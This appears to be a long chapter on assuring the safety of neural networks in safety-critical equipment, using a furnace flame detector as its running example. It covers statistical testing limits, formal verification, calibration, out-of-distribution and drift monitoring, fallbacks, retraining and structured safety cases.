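Even a change of setting that seems small can greatly increase a network's error rate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes a network trained on German traffic signs. It classified 96.5% of German test images correctly, but only 88.2% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese ones, even though the researchers had removed signs with no German equivalent. Its error rate on the Chinese signs was about five times its rate on the German ones.

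A test result applies only to the set of weights tested and the platform they ran on. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that developers train networks on powerful computers and then run them on limited aircraft hardware, which can introduce subtle differences. Engineers therefore need to test the version that will go into service. If the team retrains the network after a miss, it should restart the test count from zero, because retraining may have introduced a new fault.

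Testers can miss failures. If they overlook one failure in five at random, 600 demands with no observed failures support a claimed failure rate no lower than about 0.00625 per demand. If they always overlook the same kind of failure, running more demands will not reveal it.

These conditions help explain why standards seldom require a statistical demonstration. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing of software at SIL 4 but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to show this way. Ladkin and Littlewood find it odd that the standard sets a numerical target for a safety function but doesn't require anyone to show that the software meets its share of that target. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that standards are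 unlikely to require measurement of software reliability because engineers can measure it only in some cases. A company that does only what the standard requires may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk where measurement is possible.

### Why code coverage says little about a network

Code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run, helps programmers find gaps in their tests. It reveals little about a typical image network, because the network performs the same multiplications and additions for every picture. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test case can therefore achieve 100% coverage. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) concluded from a literature review and workshops with Swedish automotive experts that the code reviews and coverage tests in the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 don't suit deep networks.

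Testers could instead count how many of the network's units have been switched both on and off. In many networks, a unit outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative, so it is either "on" or "off". A few varied images may switch every unit both on and off without showing how the units behave together. Counting combinations is more informative, but testing them all soon becomes impossible, since 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Coverage is still useful for the ordinary code around the network, such as the program that reads the camera and operates the valve.

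### Robustness tests and searches for failures

In a robustness test, engineers alter an input in a way that shouldn't change the right answer and check whether the network's answer changes. For the furnace, they might darken the image by 5%, blur it slightly or shift it by a few pixels. A wrong answer reveals a weakness, but a right answer shows only that the network handled that one altered image correctly.

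A more demanding test searches for the worst alteration. Training uses the slope of the error to adjust the weights. Projected gradient descent, a common search method, keeps the weights fixed and uses the slope to adjust the pixels, within a set limit, to increase the error. It often finds harmful changes that random noise would almost never produce, but it can also miss them. Ladner and colleagues describe SoundnessBench, a set of test problems in which researchers deliberately hid failures that this kind of search has trouble finding.

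Engineers can also search for failures in a simulator by varying the load, fuel and soot until the network misses an unstable flame. Borg and colleagues recommend testing whole vehicle systems in simulation, which can reveal dangerous combinations of conditions quickly and without risk. As with staged test data, the proportion of failures found is not a failure rate, because the search deliberately targets conditions likely to cause failures.

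To turn the findings into a rate, engineers need to know how often the dangerous conditions occur. Suppose the search shows that the network misses instability whenever the load is below 45% and soot blocks over 18% of the light. If 1 demand in 400 arises in those conditions, they contribute 0.0025 to the failure probability, half the allowance. Misses in all other conditions must then contribute less than 0.0025, which takes about 1,200 failure-free demands to show.

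Simulation also makes long tests practical for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system that must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. They assume that each test input takes a tenth of a second. If the real system receives ten inputs a second, the expected testing time is 1.14 million years, but if it receives one a month, it is 16 days. The furnace network is closer to the second case, because 600 simulated episodes of 20 seconds each take three hours and 20 minutes.

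In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their own earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini note that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, so more depends on whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that judges the answers is right. For example, if a simulator draws 1% of flames so unrealistically that the network's response to them means nothing, even a million successful runs can't support a claimed failure rate of 0.005.

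### Checking a network's stated uncertainty

Many networks output a probability with each answer. An engineer might use it, for instance, by cutting the fuel whenever the network's probability that the flame is stable falls below 99%.

Such probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the event occurs. For example, about 10% of the flames that the network rates as 10% likely to be unstable should be unstable. Developers check this by grouping test cases with similar predicted probabilities and comparing those probabilities with the actual frequency of instability in each group.

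A network's probabilities can be accurate on average but wrong in the conditions that matter. Suppose the network gives each of 1,000 flames a 10% chance of being unstable, and 100 of them are. Half the images were taken through a clean window and half through a sooty one. If 10 of the flames seen through the clean window and 90 of those seen through the sooty one are unstable, the actual rates are 2% and 18%. An operator who relies on the 10% figure when the window is sooty underestimates the risk of instability by almost half.

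A network can be well calibrated and still fail to detect unstable flames. If 3 frames in 1,000 show an unstable flame, a network that outputs a 0.3% probability for every frame is perfectly calibrated, but its output can't be used to pick out those 3 frames. Developers therefore also have to test how well the network distinguishes unstable flames from stable ones.

A network's high stated confidence needs as much evidence as a claim that it has a low failure rate. Developers need about 3,000 independent test cases rated "99.9% stable", with no errors, to show at 95% confidence that the network is wrong at most once in 1,000 such cases. The result applies only to the conditions they tested, and a network can report high confidence for an image unlike any it was trained on. Cima and colleagues therefore treat the validation of uncertainty estimates and the detection of unfamiliar inputs as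 part of the system's safety assessment.

### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that every input in a stated region produces an acceptable output, without running them all.

A toy network compares two flame sensors, whose readings x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. It has two units,

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁),

and its output is y = h₁ + h₂. Suppose engineers need to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

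The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, as does h₂. Adding the two upper limits gives y ≤ 2. This bound is too loose because it allows both units to be large at once, which can't happen.

Splitting the region solves the problem. If x₁ is at most 0.5, then h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ at most 1, so y ≤ 1.5. If x₁ is at least 0.5, then h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ at most 0.5, so again y ≤ 1.5. The two halves cover every permitted input, which completes the proof. (The true maximum is 1, so further splitting would tighten the bound.)

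Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in the 2026 competition calculate bounds and split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose. The number of pieces can double with every round of splitting, so a tool may run out of time before it reaches an answer.

Proofs are most useful for networks with few inputs. ACAS Xu, a long-standing set of problems in the competition, consists of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and about 13,000 parameters (weights and constants). Engineers can describe a region such as "an aircraft at this range, approaching at this angle" with simple limits on the inputs and prove something about all of it. For some still smaller control networks in the competition, with two to six inputs, the task is to prove something about the entire range of states.

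Nobody can write down limits that contain every image of an unstable flame and nothing else. Researchers therefore usually start from one image and try to prove that no small change to its pixels alters the network's answer. One network in Ladner and colleagues, which sorts small pictures into ten classes, was right on 83.5% of test images. For 66.0% of them, a verifier proved that the answer was right and would stay right if every pixel value, usually stored on a scale from 0 to 255, changed by up to 2. It reached no result within 1,000 seconds on another 6.6%. A wider version of the network was slightly more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier could prove this for only 60.3% of images and timed out on 14.3%.

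The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) shows that several teams had also run their tools on it the year before. The 2026 set had 18 problems for VGG-16, some of which allowed only a single pixel to change, so its inclusion doesn't mean that anyone has verified it in general. Newer designs are even harder to verify. The two vision transformers, a common type of modern image network, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each because their designers had cut them down to make verification easier.

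Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked the required counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed tool had 94. The runner-up, which researchers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, had none. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

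Many verifiers also treat the network's calculations as exact, but the computer that runs the network rounds after each step. An output proved to be just within the limit may therefore fall outside it on the real machine, so engineers should leave a margin.

Even a correct proof doesn't give a failure rate. Proving that 600 test images are safe against small changes gives much more information about those images, but they still count as no more than 600 demands on the system. The proof also doesn't show whether the requirement was right.

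### The case against claiming very high reliability

Some functions need far lower failure rates than the furnace does. Civil aviation often requires that a system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure. They argue that testing cannot show that complex software meets such a requirement.

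Their argument starts with an observer who knows nothing about the software beforehand and sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer can give even odds that the system will run for another 1,000 without one. Even odds for a billion hours would require a billion hours without a failure first.

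An observer who already has reason to trust the software can claim more, but almost all of the extra confidence comes from that earlier trust. In a simple model, the observer first gives the software even odds of lasting b hours. After t₀ hours without failure, that figure rises to b + t₀. To claim even odds of lasting a million hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer must have given it even odds of lasting 999,000 hours before the test.

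Finding and repairing faults doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the rare ones remain. In one set of test data for a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that increasing the total testing time nearly twelvefold increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. Butler and Finelli calculated that, for an experimental program to meet an aviation-style target, finding the last fault that needed repair would take about 340,000 years, even on the generous assumption that each repair would keep improving the program at the rate of the first few.

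Both papers deal with conventional software, but this part of the argument applies equally to neural networks because it uses only inputs, outputs and time. Engineers may have less reason to trust a network before testing, since they can't check its design by reading the weights.

### Prior evidence, field data and lower targets

How much engineers can claim depends on the system, the evidence they can collect and the money available for testing. People sometimes cite the 1993 work as if it set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, but Littlewood and Strigini rejected that reading in 2011.

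Other evidence, such as a good development process, can supplement test results, but it helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show that if all n systems produced by a method have succeeded, and the observer knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 11 in 12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next system falls short.

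Evidence that a program contains no faults can support a stronger claim, because a program without faults never fails, however long it runs. Getting such evidence may be realistic for a small network if a verifier can cover its whole operating domain and the requirement is complete, but it isn't for a network that interprets camera images, when even specialists disagree about the right answers.

Field data can supply far more hours than a laboratory. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, they accumulate 30 million hours in 300 days. Developers can run a new network in shadow mode, where it receives real inputs but controls nothing. They still need a way to find out when the network was wrong, and monthly updates would interrupt the 300-day count.

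The conditions of past and future use also have to match. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system at SIL 3 because it has run for about 100 million hours without failing. That is more than three times what the formula requires, but those hours count only if future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones. They consider this implausible for such complex software.

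Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, offer a partial solution for networks. They divide the operating domain into situations, such as rain by day or clear weather by night, and estimate a failure probability for each. Under their default starting assumption, a network that has handled n cases without failing has an expected failure probability of 1 ÷ (n + 2).

Suppose a car's network has handled 598 cases in clear weather and 8 in heavy rain, all correctly. Pooling them gives 1 in 608. Separately, the estimates are 1 in 600 for clear weather and 1 in 10 for rain. If one case in ten will occur in heavy rain, the combined estimate is

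0.9 × 1/600 + 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.0115,

about seven times the pooled figure. The rain estimate is high because there is so little evidence, not because the network has failed, so the calculation shows developers where to collect more data. Herd and colleagues applied the method to a detector of people and vehicles, and it exposed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single figure hid. It still assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within each situation, and someone has to choose the right situations.

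The most practical response is often to make the system depend less on the network, as the furnace's pressure switch does. If the network and the switch share failures on 1 demand in 500, about 50 failure-free demands are enough to show that the network meets its failure limit of about 6%. Showing by testing that shared failures are that rare would take 1,500 failure-free demands, more than the 600 needed to test the complete system directly. This approach therefore reduces testing only if there are engineering reasons to expect the network and the switch to fail separately.

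Software teams have often been too optimistic that separately written versions of a program will fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of a program ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this partly to some inputs being harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

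Aviation regulators are starting with less demanding uses. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Europe's regulator, EASA, will not at first accept learned components at its two highest assurance levels for software and hardware. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration has agreed on a way to approve a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. The pilot makes the decision, and the network has a low assurance level, which means a wrong answer should have little effect on safety.

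## Monitoring, fallback and change once the network is in use

Test results apply to the conditions the engineers tested, but a furnace keeps changing in service. Soot builds up on the camera window, burners wear, and the gas supplier may change the fuel. Engineers therefore add monitors to detect signs that the network's output may be wrong, and decide beforehand what the equipment should do when a monitor raises an alarm.

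### Unfamiliar inputs, drift and plain errors

An out-of-distribution input is unlike the network's training data. If the furnace network was trained only on natural gas flames, a flame from hydrogen-rich gas might be out-of-distribution. Drift is a change over time in the inputs, or in how the inputs relate to the right answers. A camera window that gets slightly dirtier each week causes drift even if no single image looks unusual. A network can also make an error on a familiar input, such as calling an unstable flame stable even though the training data contained hundreds of unstable flames like it.

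*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the reader's operating domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training images may contain too few examples. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that the images cover well. A check of the car's position would detect that it was in China, and a comparison with the training data might flag the rare sign, but neither would reveal the failure to learn the well-covered sign.

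An input can also be unfamiliar and harmless. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "out-of-distribution" (unfamiliar) as if it meant "unsafe". The furnace network may judge hydrogen flames well, and alarms about them would then only cause needless shutdowns. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that researchers usually test monitors on familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately, although a working system receives both.

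Some drift, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift, does not show in the inputs. For example, once a nozzle has worn, a flame that looks just like earlier safe ones might go out a few seconds later. The images look the same as before, so no monitor of the images can detect the change.

### How detectors work

Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) examined how the reliability of a network's output depends on the novelty of its input, using a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Bishop's check estimates how densely the training examples lie around a new input, and treats the input as novel if few lie nearby.

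A simplified version uses one measurement, the furnace load. Suppose the training examples have loads of 70, 75, 80 and 85%. Each example adds exp(−d² ÷ 50) to a new input's score, where d is the difference between the two loads in percentage points. A load of 78% scores about 2.4. A load of 40% scores less than a ten-millionth, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.1 would flag it.

This works when the input is a few measurements but poorly for raw images, which have so many pixels that even two pictures of the same flame can be far apart. Later methods simplify the image first. Some calculate a few summary properties, and others compare the values inside the network with those that the training images produced. Another method trains a separate network to compress and rebuild familiar images, and flags any image that this network rebuilds badly. The SMIRK braking system uses this method. Some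 monitors rely only on the original network's confidence score, which can be high even for an unfamiliar image.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) describe a simple monitor for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They calculate four properties of every training image: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are. They fit a curve to the spread of each property and set limits that exclude the most extreme values, for example the most extreme 1%. In use, the monitor calculates the same properties for each new image and rejects the image if any property is outside its limits.

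If the limits on each of the four properties exclude 1% of familiar images and the properties are independent, the monitor will reject about 3.9% of familiar images (1 − 0.99⁴). It can also miss unusual combinations of properties. A bright image with few edges would pass if the training data included bright images and images with few edges, even if no training image was both bright and short of edges.

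### What recent detectors catch

Dario and colleagues combined this monitor with two others. One checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the operating domain. The other records the range of values that one of the network's last layers produces during correct detections, and rejects outputs when that layer's values fall outside the range, which can be a sign of model error. They tested all three on 2,212 simulated images of runways that were not in the network's training data. They counted an output as wrong unless the network's box around the runway closely matched the true one. The last column below follows from their figures.

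| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected (share of all images) | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 23% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 20% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Signs of model error | 20% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together caught nearly half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% of images at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the monitors were only slightly better than chance on this test.

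The monitor for unfamiliar images caught more errors on most of the deliberately spoiled images. With even a little added noise, it caught every error but also rejected nearly every image, including many that the network handled correctly. With a medium level of frosted blur, it caught only about 16% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

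Developers can also train a monitor on the network's failures. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes such a monitor for a network that detects people in photographs. Without a monitor, the network found 64.3% of the people. The researchers then used various monitors to select which images to accept, each set to a false alarm rate of 5%. With three standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs, the network found 65.1 to 65.5% of the people in the accepted images. With a monitor trained on images where the network had or had not missed someone, it found 84.5%.

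That is a large improvement for familiar images, although the network still missed about 15% of the people in the images the monitor accepted. In rain, snow and fog, the trained monitor raised the figure only from 66.1% to 71.4%. On sketches, two of the standard detectors did better than the trained monitor. The trained monitor also needs a second large image network to run alongside the first, which may take too long for a fast-moving machine.

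### The arithmetic of false alarms

A monitor that checks one image a second checks 86,400 a day. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises about 86 false alarms a day. The furnace camera takes ten images a second, so the same error rate would produce about 860 false alarms a day.

A dangerous instability occurs in the furnace only about once in ten years, so even at one image a second, the monitor would raise about 315,000 false alarms for every real instability. To limit false alarms to one a month, it could wrongly flag only about one image in 2.6 million.

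Engineers can require three flagged images in a row before the monitor raises an alarm. If the errors were independent, this would reduce false alarms to about one every 32 years. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so a monitor that wrongly flags one will often flag the next. If each false flag has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the day's 86 false flags come in about 43 bursts, and about 11 of those last long enough to cause a false alarm. Waiting for the third image also takes two seconds, which is all the time available at the furnace.

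### Watching for drift

A monitor that is poor at judging single images can still detect a lasting change. *TERMon* (2026) reports a monitor that flagged only 13.6% of unfamiliar images when set to flag about 1% of familiar ones. In a batch of 100 images, it would flag about 14 if all were unfamiliar and about one if all were familiar. If engineers act only when the monitor flags at least six, they will recognise more than 99% of unfamiliar batches and react wrongly to fewer than one familiar batch in 1,000. This assumes the images are independent, so engineers should take them some time apart.

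Engineers can detect slow changes by adding up small deviations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends the cumulative sum chart, a method from factory quality control. Suppose the furnace images normally have an average brightness of 100. Each day, engineers take the shortfall below 100, subtract an allowance of 1, and add the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. They act when the total reaches 8. If soot keeps the brightness at 97, the total grows by 2 a day and reaches 8 on the fourth day. If engineers acted only when brightness fell below 90, they would never detect this soot.

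Monitoring a network's inputs and outputs can reveal changes that don't show up in performance figures. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. The average performance of an X-ray classifier barely changed in the first wave, but a monitor of its images and outputs detected the change after a delay. Such monitors may need a lot of data. When the researchers artificially raised the proportion of male patients, the monitor detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images but no increase with 500. A small clinic might take months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

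A drift alarm doesn't show that performance has fallen. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered the values inside two X-ray classifiers while leaving the outputs effectively unchanged. A monitor of the internal values raised an alarm in all six trials, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

Engineers need the correct answers for some recent cases to find out whether performance has fallen. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, a 2025 review, therefore considers performance checks better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring. A drift alarm is a good reason to bring the next audit forward. Auditors should also report performance separately for each important condition, because averages can hide a decline in one group of patients (*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital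 Health*, 2025).

### Falling back to a safe state

A fallback is what the equipment does when it stops relying on the network. Its purpose is to reach or maintain a safe state, in which the hazard is under control. A furnace can stay safe indefinitely with its fuel off, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. If its runway detector fails during an approach, the aircraft needs another source of guidance, or it must climb away and try again, which takes fuel and a working means of navigation. Stopping can also be dangerous on the ground, for example when a car is in the fast lane of a motorway.

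The fallback also has to work in time. The furnace system has two seconds to shut off the fuel, so if the valve takes 0.8 seconds to close, the network and monitor have 1.2 seconds to detect the problem.

Unlike the independent pressure switch, a fallback triggered by a monitor is also limited by what the monitor catches. If the furnace network misses one demand in 20 and the monitor catches half of those misses, the system still fails on one demand in 40, even if the fallback always works.

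Hodge and colleagues describe research systems in which large AI models choose or devise a fallback on the spot. This might help a robot in a situation nobody planned for, but developers would need evidence that the improvised fallback is safe, and this may be as hard to get as evidence about the original network. A simple fallback that engineers can test in advance is better wherever one exists.

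### Can a person be the fallback?

Designers often plan for a person to take over when the network fails, but critics object that this isn't dependable. The person has to notice the alarm, understand the situation and act, perhaps after months in which nothing went wrong. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 300 metres in the ten seconds a driver might need to take over. On the furnace, nobody could reliably take over within two seconds. The IET notes that users may also be distracted, tired or ill, and automation bias may make them slow to doubt the machine.

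People can still be a useful fallback when they have enough time and information. The IET wants designers to ensure that, for every foreseen failure, a person can make the system safe before an accident happens. Engineers can test whether a design meets this condition by timing ordinary operators in trials with unexpected alarms. The furnace fails the test, but operators on a ship that is taking on hydrogen may have time to deal with a small leak. If they do nothing, an automatic shutdown protects the ship.

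Designers can also divide the work so that the machine takes the urgent action and a person handles the recovery. For example, the furnace valve closes automatically, and an operator decides when it is safe to relight the burner. If the design relies on a person taking over, the safety calculation should assume that this reduces the risk only modestly. A person who fails one time in ten reduces the accident rate by at most a factor of ten, and by less if the monitor sometimes fails to raise the alarm.

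### Logging, maintenance and withdrawal

After an incident, investigators need to reconstruct what the network received and what it did. The log should therefore record the time, the version of the weights, the sensor data, the network's output, the monitor's result and any action by the operator. At ten images a second and 100 kilobytes an image, the furnace camera produces about 86 gigabytes a day. The company could keep the last hour of images and save it permanently whenever something trips. It could also save a random sample from normal running, without which auditors would have little chance of finding errors that nobody noticed at the time.

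The 2024 text of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Providers generally have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, and sooner if someone has died. Companies should also report near misses internally and to the supplier. For example, if the pressure switch cuts the fuel while the network still rates the flame as stable, the network has probably missed a real need for a shutdown, and every other furnace using the same network weights may have the same fault.

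Sensors need regular maintenance because the network depends on them. The furnace's reference lamp shows how much light the soot blocks, so the company could clean the window when the soot blocks 15%, before it reaches the operating domain's 20% limit. The IET warns that maintenance can also introduce faults, for example if a technician downloads the configuration for a different machine. It wants engineers to assess the impact of any change that affects safety and then retest the system.

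Managers should decide before start-up what would make them withdraw the network. They can't wait for the failure rate to rise when the furnace places only one real demand on the network in ten years. More practical criteria include a single confirmed miss, a failed camera check, or a drift alarm that nobody has explained within a week. If the network is part of the furnace's protection, the company must stop the furnace or provide other protection while the network is withdrawn.

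There is little evidence about how well these practices work. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, logging and release controls and found that few had evaluated them in realistic operation. In aviation, *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) describes practical guidance for the operating phase as vague or dependent on processes that developers and operators devise themselves.

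### Retraining and plans agreed in advance

Engineers should find the cause of drift before they retrain the network. If the cause is a dirty window, they should clean it, because retraining on sooty images would only adapt the network to the dirt. The IET adds that an attacker may be causing the drift by feeding the system misleading data, in which case retraining on those data would help the attacker.

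Retraining produces a new design, which needs an impact assessment, new tests and approval from someone outside the development team. The company should keep the old version in case it needs to revert. Nirujan and colleagues describe release systems that automatically block an update if it misses a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable record of its origin. This prevents hasty releases, but it catches only the problems that the thresholds cover.

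Hodge and colleagues point out that a change in the data may also require engineers to retrain the monitor and revise the safety case. A monitor that checks the network's internal values can't be relied on after the network is retrained, because the same values may then mean something different.

The US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes "learned" AI, which finishes training before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in service and needs additional oversight. Continuous learning makes approval especially difficult because the system in use soon differs from the version the engineers tested.

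A compromise is to agree future changes with the regulator in advance. US law has allowed this for medical devices since 2022, through what the Food and Drug Administration calls a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their possible effects. It can then make those changes without a new application. The EU's AI Act similarly does not treat a change as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and the original conformity assessment covered it.

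A plan for the furnace might allow retraining on new images from the same type of camera, provided the new version misses at most one of 950 fresh test episodes. It would not allow a new fuel or the removal of the pressure switch. The plan should also limit how many retrained versions the company can test. A network at the failure limit has about a 5% chance of passing each test, so if the company tests ten such versions, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

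### When is it still the same system?

A safety claim applies to a particular combination of weights, code, sensors, hardware, settings, operating domain and role. If any of these changes, engineers need to show that the claim still holds, although a small change may need only a short analysis.

For safety purposes, a network retrained from a different random start is a new network, even if the requirements, data and code are the same. Suppose a developer retrains the robot-cell network this way, and the old and new versions each miss 6 of the same 600 test entries, but none of the misses are the same. The scores are identical, yet any warnings technicians received about the old network's weak points are now wrong.

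Replacing the camera may change every input to the network, even though the weights stay the same. Even a camera with the same part number might have new software that sharpens edges. Engineers can run both cameras side by side and compare the network's outputs, but the trial must include unstable flames, because the outputs could agree on every stable flame and still differ on unstable ones.

A supplier's unannounced update is harder to deal with because the company may not know about it. If the weights are on site, a program can calculate a checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if any weight changes, and block start-up if it differs from the approved one. This doesn't work if the network runs on the supplier's servers. The company could send the same 500 reference images every day and compare the answers, but if an update changes the answer for one image in 1,000, this test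 has about a 61% chance of missing it. The company should not use the network for a safety function unless the supplier agrees to keep the version unchanged.

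## Combining the evidence into a case for safety

By the time the furnace network is ready for use, its developers have a hazard analysis, a table of operating conditions, data records, test results and a plan for monitoring. Someone still has to decide whether all this is enough. They can check whether the developers met a list of objectives for building and testing a network, or they can argue step by step from the evidence to the claim that the furnace is safe.

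### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a letter V. The left side runs down from the system's requirements to the code, and the right side runs back up through tests at each level. In 2020, EASA and Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops automatic flight systems, published a W-shaped version for neural networks. The developers train a network and test it, then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again. EASA called this a first major step in defining "learning assurance", its term for gaining confidence in a learned component.

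In the follow-up report, Cima and colleagues explain what each step involves. The last column below applies their description to the furnace, assuming it also has the independent pressure switch.

| Step | What it must deliver | Furnace example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | Requirements for the system and for the network's part in it | Miss at most 6% of unstable flames |
| Data management | Training, validation and test sets that meet the requirements | Labelled recordings, with each episode in one set only |
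| Learning process management | Performance measures, candidate designs, a rule for choosing between them, and the training set-up | A decision to compare candidates by missed episodes, not missed frames |
| Model training | One trained network, chosen with the validation set | The best of several candidates |
| Learning process verification | Test results that show how well the network generalises and where it fails | No misses in 50 new episodes |
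| Model implementation | A version that runs on the target computer | Weights rounded to fit the furnace controller |
| Inference model verification and integration | Evidence that the converted version is still accurate, and fast and small enough | The test episodes rerun on the controller |
| Independent data and learning verification | Confirmation that the data meet the requirements and that the developers used them correctly | An outside check that no test episode entered training |
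| Requirements verification | Evidence that the network and the whole system meet their requirements | A trial of the camera, controller and valve together |

The second round of tests is needed because a small controller may store each weight less precisely than the training computer did. If the threshold for cutting the fuel is 50%, and the network rates a flame as 50.1% likely to be unstable on the training computer but 49.9% on the controller, the controller leaves the fuel on.

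These steps give a regulator specific things to inspect, but the requirements determine how good the network has to be. A team could complete every step properly and still deliver a network that misses half of all unstable flames, if the requirements allowed it. Completing the steps doesn't guarantee approval either. EASA's binding rules are still in draft, and Cima and colleagues' report carries a disclaimer that it creates no expectation of certification.

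### A safety argument, premise by premise

A safety case starts from what the company wants to show. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts that people can trust. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

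For the furnace with its pressure switch, a short safety case might run as follows.

1. Dangerous instability occurs at most once in ten years, and the company can tolerate one explosion in 2,000 years. The protection may therefore fail on at most 1 demand in 200.
2. The network misses at most 6% of unstable flames. It caught all 50 in an independent test.
3. The pressure switch fails on at most 5% of demands, according to service records.
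4. At most 1 demand in 500 defeats both the network and the switch through a shared cause. On all other demands they fail independently. Engineers concluded this from a review of the sensors, wiring and valves.
5. The furnace stays within the network's operating domain whenever the fuel is on.
6. The protection therefore fails on at most 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.06 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005 of demands, or 1 in 200, which meets the target.

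The arithmetic is right, so the conclusion holds if all five premises do. The weakest premise is the claim about shared causes. The network's miss rate and the switch's failure rate are both based on counts of what happened, but the figure of 1 in 500 is based on the engineers' judgement. If the true figure is ten times higher, at 1 in 50, the protection fails on about 1 demand in 44.

Doubling the network's miss rate would do slightly more harm than doubling the rate of shared failures. But the test makes a doubled miss rate very unlikely, because a network that missed 12% of unstable flames would have had only about a 0.2% chance of catching all 50. No comparable test rules out a doubled rate of shared failures. The company would therefore gain more from looking for shared causes of failure than from improving the network further.

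Small doubts also add up. If the engineers were 95% sure of each of the five premises, and their doubts were unrelated, they could be only about 77% sure that all five were true.

Most steps in the W-shaped process support the claim about the network's miss rate. Evidence about shared causes has to come from the design of the whole furnace, so a company that worked only on the network's objectives could easily neglect the premise about shared causes, which is the weakest.

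### Kurd and Kelly's criteria

In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, Kurd and Kelly (2003) set out what a safety case for any neural network should show. Their top claim is that the network is acceptably safe to perform a specified function in its context. Four criteria support it:

- The network performs the intended function, or a part of it for which engineers can identify and control every hazard.
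- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, and further learning doesn't spoil answers that were previously right.
- It tolerates faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the specified set. It might detect and suppress them, for example. Kurd and Kelly treat this criterion as optional, depending on the application.
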